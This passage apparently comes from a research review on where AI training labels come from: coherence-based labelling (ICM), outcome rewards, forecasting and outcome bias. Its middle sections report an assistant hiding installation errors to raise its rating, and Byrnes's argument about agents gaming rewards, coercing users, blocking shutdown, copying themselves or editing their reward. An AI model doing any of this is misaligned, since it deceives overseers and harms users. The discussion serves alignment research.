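ICM begins by giving random labels to a few claims, typically eight. With no initial labels, the model has no examples to learn the task from, and its accuracy is close to chance. If every claim starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck. ICM then repeatedly picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it whichever label the model finds more probable given the other labels. Each time, it fixes any contradictions this creates and calculates the change Δ in the score. If the score has gone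 up, ICM keeps the new labels. Otherwise it keeps them with probability e^(Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", starts at 10 and falls with the number of steps n as 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n). A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

To repair a contradiction, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two conflicting claims and selects the pair with the highest score. Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained when they relied on the score alone, because its penalty for contradictions was too weak. With α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, and a rise of just 0.04 in the summed log probability offsets that.

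ICM repairs inconsistencies between labels before deciding whether to accept a new one, so when the new label is right and the old ones are wrong, it can correct an old label and then score the result. If it scored the new label first, it might reject it for clashing with the old ones. ICM needed two to four steps per claim on average.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues labelled 2,000 to 2,600 examples from each of three datasets, fine-tuned Llama models on the labels, and tested the models on other examples. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it had to judge whether an answer was true. For Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each, it had to judge which response was more helpful and harmless. The table gives test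 accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on comparison labels | Trained on labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 |

On the first two datasets, ICM scored about one point below training on the true labels, and results varied between runs by nearly as much. On Alpaca, it beat human labels by 2.5 points. On every dataset, it also beat labels from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model already trained on human feedback. The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the labels had leaked. They reran the algorithm on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

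The three accuracies measure agreement with different things. GSM8K comes closest to outcome evidence, because each problem has a known answer. Wen and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with a reference solution. TruthfulQA has reference answers to factual questions. For Alpaca, the reference was a majority vote of four people, and nobody checked which response was more useful to the person who asked. The 68.0 therefore means that the model agreed with the majority 68% of the time.

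This also suggests why ICM could beat human labels on Alpaca. Each training label there came from one annotator, who may have been tired or eccentric, whereas a vote of four smooths out some of that. A pretrained model with a good sense of what people usually prefer could predict the vote better than a model trained on individual lapses, without knowing anything more about which response works. (ICM also beat human annotators at guessing the gender of blog authors, where the truth was on record.)

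### An assistant trained without human labels

The basic version of ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, which is impossible with the data companies use to train commercial assistants, because a single example can run to thousands of words. For these data, Wen and co-authors, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced prompting with fine-tuning. They split the examples into several parts and relabelled each part in turn, using a model trained on the labels of all the other parts. Where labels clashed, they kept the one the model was most confident about and changed the rest to fit.

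They applied this method to 5,000 pairs of outputs, using the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label whether output A was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than output B. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. Finally, they used each reward model to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

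The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on tasks with clear right answers.

A third reward model, from the larger Claude 4 Opus, supplied these scores. It scores answers higher when they resemble the ones it was trained to favour, so the two assistants' similar scores don't show that they were equally useful to anyone. Mathematics and code are also the areas where a developer could most easily have checked the answers directly, by running the programs or comparing solutions.

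The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable to ICM. Wen and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is already marked. With 5,000 pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on ICM's labels reached about 79% accuracy, and the one trained on human labels for the same pairs did better on average. On two of the hardest test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels got 66% right. ICM's advantage came from labelling more pairs. Reward models trained on its labels for 5,000 pairs beat those trained on human labels for 512, by 6% with Sonnet and by 15.2% with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. A developer who can afford thousands of careful human labels for a strong model would therefore still do better to buy them.

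### Which parts of the method matter

Wen and colleagues tested whether any fairly accurate set of labels would work as well as ICM's, since models may tolerate many errors in their training labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's, so evidently it matters which labels are wrong. They think ICM's labels, including the mistaken ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task, so the model can learn from them as a single concept.

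The choice of starting labels made less difference. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, in a test on TruthfulQA with a small Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately. Removing the contradiction rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only a little, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always ended with the same label on everything. They conclude that the method's success comes mostly from mutual predictability and that the rules mainly prevent that outcome. An earlier method for finding truth through logical consistency alone did far worse on all three datasets.

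*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up, reports results from prompting the same kind of models with a few randomly labeled examples. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many true labels. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples show the model what sort of task it faces and what form the answer takes. Much of the gap between 48% and 77% on GSM8K may therefore have little to do with coherence. According to Anthropic, a simple method that repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back as examples often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

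The datasets also favored such methods, because true and false claims were roughly balanced, every claim had an objective answer, and no other feature of the text stood out more than truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that leakage may account for part of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA. The paper does not rerun ICM under its own conditions, because ICM could not be reproduced well enough.

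### A private taste in poems

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, had a model write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and marked that one as preferred every time. They asked the Llama model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The sun-lover's preferences are about as coherent as preferences can be, since one rule predicts every choice. But someone who always prefers the poem without the sun is equally coherent, as is someone who always prefers the shorter one, so coherence can't determine whose taste the model should reproduce. Wen and colleagues call this problem a lack of salience, meaning that the model doesn't associate a poem's quality with the sun, so nothing leads the search to settle on that rule.

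This failure separates ICM from the view that preferences can be judged only by their consistency with one another. That view is strongest for tastes of this kind, where no fact could show the person wrong, and it concerns the coherence of her own choices. ICM measures how coherent the labels are according to the model. These two kinds of coherence may coincide if most people share a standard and have written about it at length, but to learn a private taste, a developer has to ask the person.

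### Moral judgements

Moral judgements are an obvious candidate for the method, because people write about them constantly and developers struggle to find labels that everyone accepts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main source was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "it is polite to quit a job without notice". On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time for every model. This agreement rate was higher than that of the models' commercial chat versions, and at least as high as the rate after fine-tuning on human labels.

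They also used ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts everyday scenarios by moral theory. The gains were uneven:

| Type of judgement | Model | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common-sense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The test items hardly show that coherence fails exactly where consequences matter, a pattern that would support the outcome view. The task in one item is to pick the more pleasant option: playing hide and seek with a little brother who giggles whenever he is caught, or playing until he is tired enough to nap without whining. The question already includes the consequences, and it is hard because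 the two afternoons are about equally nice.

The test for social bias used a benchmark adapted from Delphi, an earlier experiment on machine moral judgement. It combines 38 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 claims, for example that women have the right to equal pay. Pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%. The design suits ICM particularly well because the right answer to each statement is the same for all 213 groups. A method that favours labels that predict one another will tend to carry the majority answer over to the remaining groups, even when that answer is wrong.

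Finally, they trained a reward model on ICM labels for 4,000 claims, then used it to label a set of about 199,000. It agreed with the crowd on 71.3% to 75.4% of new judgements, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. A model trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised version, although they don't name a judge when describing the comparison.

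All these accuracies measure agreement with people's opinions. The Norm Bank is presented as a record of what its participants think rather than a guide to what is right. ETHICS used annotators from the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded cases on which too few of them agreed. The experiments are good evidence that pretrained models can reproduce widely shared moral views without fresh labels, but coherence with the crowd's other opinions can't establish whether those views are correct.

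### Coherence as compression

None of this explains why labels that predict one another should tend to be true. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They consider a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, one for each question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

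An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p. Coherence with the sign reversed is therefore the number of bits needed to write down all the answers for a reader who has the same model. Maximising coherence means choosing the set of answers that compresses best, and a set that follows from a few familiar ideas takes fewer bits than one full of surprises.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% divide equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise, 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. It takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for each of the others, so the most coherent pair of answers contains neither of the individually most popular ones.

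ICM's objective differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, whereas Qiu and colleagues predict each one only from those before it. This can change which answers score best. Suppose that only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both, but that whoever uses it on one always uses it on the other. Each answer still predicts the other perfectly, so ICM would give the pair the highest possible score. Qiu and colleagues' measure would rank the pair below the other combinations, because it takes 6.6 bits and they take 2.0. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about beliefs that support each other in a circle. Qiu and colleagues expect the two objectives to nearly agree in large datasets, where a few more examples hardly change any prediction.

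Large datasets have a drawback, though, because the 6.6-bit penalty for a strange idea counts only once, however many labels the idea explains. Suppose the model assigns each label a probability of 99% under the strange idea and 95% under the ordinary one. Over 2,000 labels, the strange idea needs about 119 fewer bits, which far outweighs its penalty. Both measures therefore favour concepts that the model can apply with confidence, which need not be the ones it initially rated most plausible.

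The theory links compression to accuracy through a standard kind of guarantee. Suppose a developer has N examples with correct labels, and a candidate set of answers that takes L bits to describe. Except with probability δ, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those examples by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 2,000 labelled examples and δ at 5%, the margin is about 23 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and about 11 points for one that takes 20. Short descriptions are safer because there are few of them, so one is less likely to fit the examples by luck.

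The number of bits needed to encode an answer depends on the model that encodes it. According to the main theorem, a developer who trades fit against length in this way gets the best guaranteed accuracy when the encoding model is as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

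Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives only a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, and that another method could still do better in ordinary ones. They have not compared their approach with rival methods. The guarantee also depends on N, the number of labelled examples, and it guarantees nothing for ICM, which uses none. They conjecture that because a pretrained model already reflects its past training examples, seeking coherence under that model may be roughly the same as fitting those examples too. They support this with a heuristic argument but do not prove it.

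Qiu and colleagues ran small experiments, which they call preliminary. A Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths questions in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and its accuracy on separate questions rose from roughly 30% to 40%. But the average run peaked at 45.9% about halfway through and then declined. The researchers suggest stopping early, but a developer would need some correct answers to tell when accuracy has started to fall.

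In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions, then repeatedly revised each answer to fit the others. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the effect was especially clear. The answers did become more alike, which is what the procedure rewards.

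### Whether this is still coherence alone

Qiu and colleagues openly call the whole process semi-supervised, because the search for coherence uses no labels but the pretrained model already contains the supervised signal. The four claims about lying and hacking illustrate this on a small scale, since only the model's knowledge of what "harmless" means distinguishes the reversed labelling from the correct one.

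The developer influences the labels too, because she writes the claim the model judges, and "more helpful" will produce different labels from "more polite". She also decides which labels contradict each other. To do that, she must decide when two options count as the same, which is the difficulty Broome raised about human preferences. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

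The pretrained model's contribution depends on its training text, some of which reports outcomes. Medical texts describe trials in which antibiotics did nothing for colds, so a model that has learned from them may label the advice to rest as better, correcting the annotator who believed in antibiotics. That label rests indirectly on outcome evidence, which coherence only helps to retrieve. The model has no such reports for a new piece of software or a particular professor's reaction to an email. It can judge these only by their resemblance to cases it has read about, and the popular beliefs in its training text may also be consistent and wrong.

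So ICM only weakly supports the claim that coherence is enough. Its successes are better evidence that developers can recover a good deal of human judgement, and some human evidence, from a pretrained model without paying annotators to supply it again. That may save them a lot of work where standards are widely shared.

Qiu and colleagues state that the method can be expected to work only if the correct set of answers takes fewer bits to describe than an average set drawn from the model. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The model can meet this condition even if it is wrong on many individual questions, but confirming that it does for a given task requires knowing at least some of the correct answers from another source.

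## The case for evidence about outcomes

For many tasks, the obvious other source of evidence is what happens when somebody uses the answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from such consequences. Silver worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### Judging in advance and learning from consequences

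Silver and Sutton call the usual kind of rating "human prejudgement". An expert rates a health assistant's advice, or picks the best of several suggestions, before anyone has followed it. They think this normally puts a ceiling on the system's performance, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Suppose that short, widely spaced tests teach Spanish better than rereading a textbook, but look lazy to the raters. Their comparisons then train the system to recommend rereading, and adding raters who agree with them won't help. People can recognise good answers that they couldn't have written, so the system can surpass its raters' own ability, but its performance is still limited by what they can recognise.

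Another argument for outcome evidence is historical. A system trained on experts' answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. The experts of any one period might have agreed with each other almost perfectly, but people still had to run experiments and change their minds to get beyond each way of thinking.

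Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded rewards", signals that come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton also count some human feedback as grounded, such as a user's report of how a cake tasted, how tired she was after exercising, or how much her headache still hurts. Predicting from the recipe that the cake will be delicious doesn't count, because it judges the cake before anyone has eaten it.

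Grounded rewards overlap with outcome evidence but are not quite the same. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible signals includes likes and visits, which may record only the impression something made on people.

They accept that no single measurement could serve every user, and suggest letting users guide which measurements are used. A neural network would combine the system's exchanges with the user and its measurements of the world into one reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she later says she is unhappy with the results, her feedback would change how the network selects and weighs the measurements. Someone has to judge which outcomes are valuable, and here the user does, while the measurements show how far the system has met her goal.

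Silver and Sutton's strongest evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. It generated 100 million more by trial and error with a formal proof system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. In these fields, a proof checker or the rules of the game can settle every result. Silver and Sutton offer no comparable experiment on everyday advice, where results are slower and harder to measure.

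### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Raters may also miss facts that they would have understood if they had seen them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log of its commands. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages.

They write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s. The rater sees only an observation o, from which she forms a belief B(s′ | o) about each sequence s′ that might have produced it. The apparent value of s is then the average

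G_obs(s) = B(s₁ | o) × G(s₁) + B(s₂ | o) × G(s₂) + …

where o is what she sees when s happens. She compares two logs by putting their apparent values into the Bradley–Terry formula. Her choices fit a single scale exactly, so she passes even the strictest test of coherence. But with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, and training then favours whatever looks best to her.

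An example with invented values shows what can go wrong. The assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth 6 to the user, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. Success always leaves a message in the log. An empty log means the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure.

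Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and a trusting rater considers the two explanations of an empty log equally likely. She values an empty log at −3. Now suppose the chance of success is 10%, and a suspicious rater is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. She values it at −5.4.

| What the assistant does | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
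|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |

With the trusting rater, the assistant should install the software and show any errors, but it earns a higher rating by hiding them. Half of the attempts fail, and she overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the truly best policy.

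With the suspicious rater, the best choice is to skip an installation that will probably fail. But skipping looks like a cover-up, so training favours trying the installation in full view, which fails nine times out of ten. This removes the rater's 5.4-point underestimate of the assistant but lowers the true value from 0 to −3. Overjustification means that a policy reduces the rater's underestimation error but achieves a lower true value than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their simulations with these two pairs of probabilities, the trained agents made the same choices as in the table.

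Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If training then leads to a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the rater, the trained policy must show at least one of the two failures. This follows from an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

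The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the difference between its apparent and actual performance is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best policy. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

A developer might try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases by giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The agent then made the best choice in three cases, though they attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the rater's comparisons. It can assign a very high value to success with errors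 hidden, and a low one to success with errors shown, without contradicting any of the rater's choices. Showing the rater what happened can resolve this ambiguity, but more comparisons of the same logs can't. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with some expensive ones based on full views.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate average values over every possible sequence of events, which real raters don't do. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. However, their theorem doesn't quantify the lost value, and the problem disappears when the rater sees everything that matters, as when someone reads two goldfish poems and chooses the one she enjoys more.

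### Forecasts ranked by what occurred

The labels for preference pairs can come directly from events. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. One asked whether the tennis player Sebastian Korda would reach the quarterfinals of the Australian Open. They trained on the 9,800 questions whose answers were known by mid-December 2024 and tested on the 2,300 settled later.

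Two 14-billion-parameter models read news summaries, reasoned about a question and gave a probability. Each model answered again, up to four more times, until it gave a different probability. This produced pairs of forecasts for 9,427 questions. The researchers marked the forecast closer to the outcome as preferred. If the event did not happen, for example, they preferred a forecast of 4% to one of 8%. The researchers trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, without asking anyone which reasoning looked better.

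They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. As a control, they also trained each model on the same pairs with the rankings randomised.

| Model | Before training | After training on random rankings | After training on outcome rankings |
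|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The trained models did about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 0.196. The comparison with the control is good evidence that the outcomes helped, because both versions of each model received the same news and reasoning.

Training also made very wrong forecasts slightly more common. The DeepSeek model scored worse than 0.5 on 8.5% of questions after training, up from 7.5%, but it also scored better than 0.05 on 33%, up from 23%.

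The ranking rule may be partly responsible. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model gives forecasts of 5% and 30%. Seven times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and each time the 5% forecast ranks higher. The 30% forecast still has the better average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.27, because the 5% forecast is much further off when the event does happen. But a pair records only which forecast was closer, so a large error counts no more than a small one.

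A follow-up, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used the negative Brier score itself as the reward. The same problem returned through a common algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each one's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. With only two forecasts, this division makes every win the same size, as in a preference pair. A model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and sometimes gave unlikely events a probability of zero. When the researchers removed the division, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They had to penalize such text to keep training stable.

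The best system in the follow-up used a different algorithm and combined seven forecasts for each question. Its Brier score of 0.190 beat OpenAI's o1, at 0.202, but Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. The original model had scored 0.215, so outcome training closed less than half the gap between it and Polymarket's bettors.

Outcomes are easier to compare in forecasting than in most cases, because one event scores both forecasts and neither forecast changes the event. By contrast, a student who writes two versions of an email to his professor can get a reply only to the one he sends.

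### Verifiable rewards in 2026

Developers now routinely use verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding, where results arrive almost immediately. Researchers developing other methods use them as a standard baseline. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), for instance, compares a new training method with verifiable rewards on four mathematics and planning tasks, and reports that the new method performs better even when it samples one answer per question and the baseline samples eight.

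Other researchers are extending outcome rewards to slower and noisier events. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training environment in which models search for information and forecast a continuing stream of real events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web before answering Polymarket questions, using a reward based on the Brier score. Training improved the model's calibration, or how closely its probabilities matched the actual frequency of events, by 30–40%, and its average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25. It also beat four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in the same test. But its Brier score was 0.254, no better than answering 50% to every question, so beating those models is little evidence that its forecasts would be useful.

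### What a system trained on outcomes comes to want

Measuring outcomes accurately does not guarantee that a system will pursue what its developers intended. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce powerful agents that do not care whether people live or die.

Byrnes objects partly because of reward hacking. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on actual exercise, a powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop her from switching the agent off. An agent given five years to improve her Spanish results might bribe the examiner. Silver suggested on a podcast that an agent could change course when people show distress, though he doesn't claim to have a full answer. Byrnes replies that the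 agent could then gain reward by forcing or altering people to show happiness. He doesn't think letting users adjust the mix of signals helps, because he expects every available mix to reward dangerous behaviour.

The other part would apply even if the reward were perfect. Byrnes has in mind an agent that chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value and receives the actual reward only after acting. Training brings the estimate closer to the reward, but the two may differ for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An agent might likewise protect aims its designers never intended. If its plan involves copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, a correction afterwards may come too late.

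Preference data can use outcome evidence without the long-running agents that Silver and Sutton envisage. A developer can collect outcomes for a fixed set of answers, label the pairs and only then train the model. Turtel and colleagues' models produced a probability and could not affect the events that decided which forecast was better. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might reduce the danger, but objects that using them means giving up the ability to make good long-term plans. That loss is serious for an agent meant to manage someone's health for years, but matters much less for a model that answers one question at a time. Relying on raters' impressions does not avoid the problem either, since Lang and colleagues' assistant earned its higher rating by hiding errors from the rater.

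Byrnes also thinks today's language models differ because they inherit most of their behaviour, including ordinary decency, from the human writing they learned to imitate. Outcome labels only adjust that behaviour. This part of the reply weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that future systems will get their behaviour mainly from reinforcement learning and will treat people as a resource to exploit. He thinks that some reward function could probably make such a system both capable and compassionate, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

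## The case for judging decisions rather than results

Results can mislead even when a system cannot tamper with them, because they depend partly on luck. A surgeon can be right to operate and still lose the patient. This is the main reason for judging an answer only by what was known at the time.

### Luck in a single trial

Suppose good advice succeeds 90% of the time and poor advice 60%. A developer gives each to one person and prefers whichever succeeds.

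| Good advice | Poor advice | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 36% | Correct |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 54% | None |
| Fails | Fails | 4% | None |
| Fails | Succeeds | 6% | Wrong |

Only 42% of the developer's comparisons are decisive, and about 14% of those (6 in 42) favour the poor advice. A thousand comparisons would yield about 420 labels, 60 of them wrong. A judge who knew the two success rates could label all thousand pairs correctly without running a trial.

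Repeated trials average this kind of luck away. If ten people follow each piece of advice, the poor advice has more successes only about 2.6% of the time. Developers may not need to repeat the trial for each answer, since a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. Luck makes the labels noisier, but good advice still wins six decisive comparisons for every one it loses, so a Bradley–Terry model that can tell the two kinds of advice apart will score the good advice ln 6, or about 1.8 points, higher.

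Averaging outcomes works badly when disasters are rare. Suppose someone who has been drinking asks how to get home, and driving saves the taxi fare and ends safely on 999 trips in 1,000. A developer who prefers whichever answer left the user better off will prefer driving in 99.9% of trials, however many she runs. She could add up gains and losses instead of counting wins, but 100 trips have a 90% chance of including no crash. A judge who knows the dangers of drink-driving can reject the advice to drive without waiting for a crash.

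### Outcome bias

Luck causes a different problem when a person judges a decision after seeing its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested in five experiments whether people can ignore a result when they already have all the relevant facts. In one experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died.

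The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcomes were good. Each of the four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes did the same.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

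Someone reading a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

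In another experiment, students taking a course on decision making read about a classmate who drew cards for a prize and won if the card was red. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks was sensible after a black card, but staying would have been better after a red one, because it was evidence that the unknown deck contained many more red cards. Yet when the classmate won both draws, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and only one became less so. When the classmate lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less so.

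An annotator who reads what happened to a user before rating the answer is in much the same position. If the advice was sound but the user was unlucky, she may rate it lower while believing that the outcome didn't influence her.

However, the participants in these experiments knew the odds. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had, or when many similar decisions help people learn the probabilities. Annotators rarely know how often a piece of advice works, and the annotator who believed in antibiotics for colds was wrong about how often they work. Outcome bias is therefore a good reason to show her success rates over many cases instead of one patient's story, but not to withhold results altogether.

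### The regret model of preference

If people judge decisions rather than results, developers also need a different formula to infer rewards from their choices. In tasks with many steps, such as driving, annotators often compare short segments of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose using regret instead, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. For an action a in situation s,

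regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

In an example from the follow-up *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), two segments each earn −2 points. One contains only the best moves and has no regret, while the other wastes moves and has a regret of 4. The summed-reward model predicts that annotators will split evenly between the segments, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the efficient one.

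Knox and colleagues also use regret to separate the quality of a choice from luck, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Suppose the ticket costs $1 and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying $500, so buyers lose 50 cents on average. One segment shows somebody buying a winning ticket, and the other shows somebody keeping the dollar. If each dollar counts as one point of reward, the summed-reward model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the winning ticket. But buying has a regret of 0.5 whether the ticket wins or loses, so the regret model predicts that 62% will prefer keeping the dollar.

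When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences about behaviour in a simple grid world, the regret model predicted those preferences better than the summed-reward model did. Agents trained on rewards inferred with the regret model also did more of what people wanted. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings, including when annotators make no random errors.

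The grid-world experiment is good evidence that people consider where a segment is heading as well as the rewards in it. They would rather see a car scrape a wall while escaping a crash than see an undamaged car speed towards one. But nothing in that grid world happened by chance, so the experiment couldn't test whether people disregard luck, and the students who rated the roulette gambles clearly didn't disregard it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions and the interface, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores training people to follow a chosen preference model.

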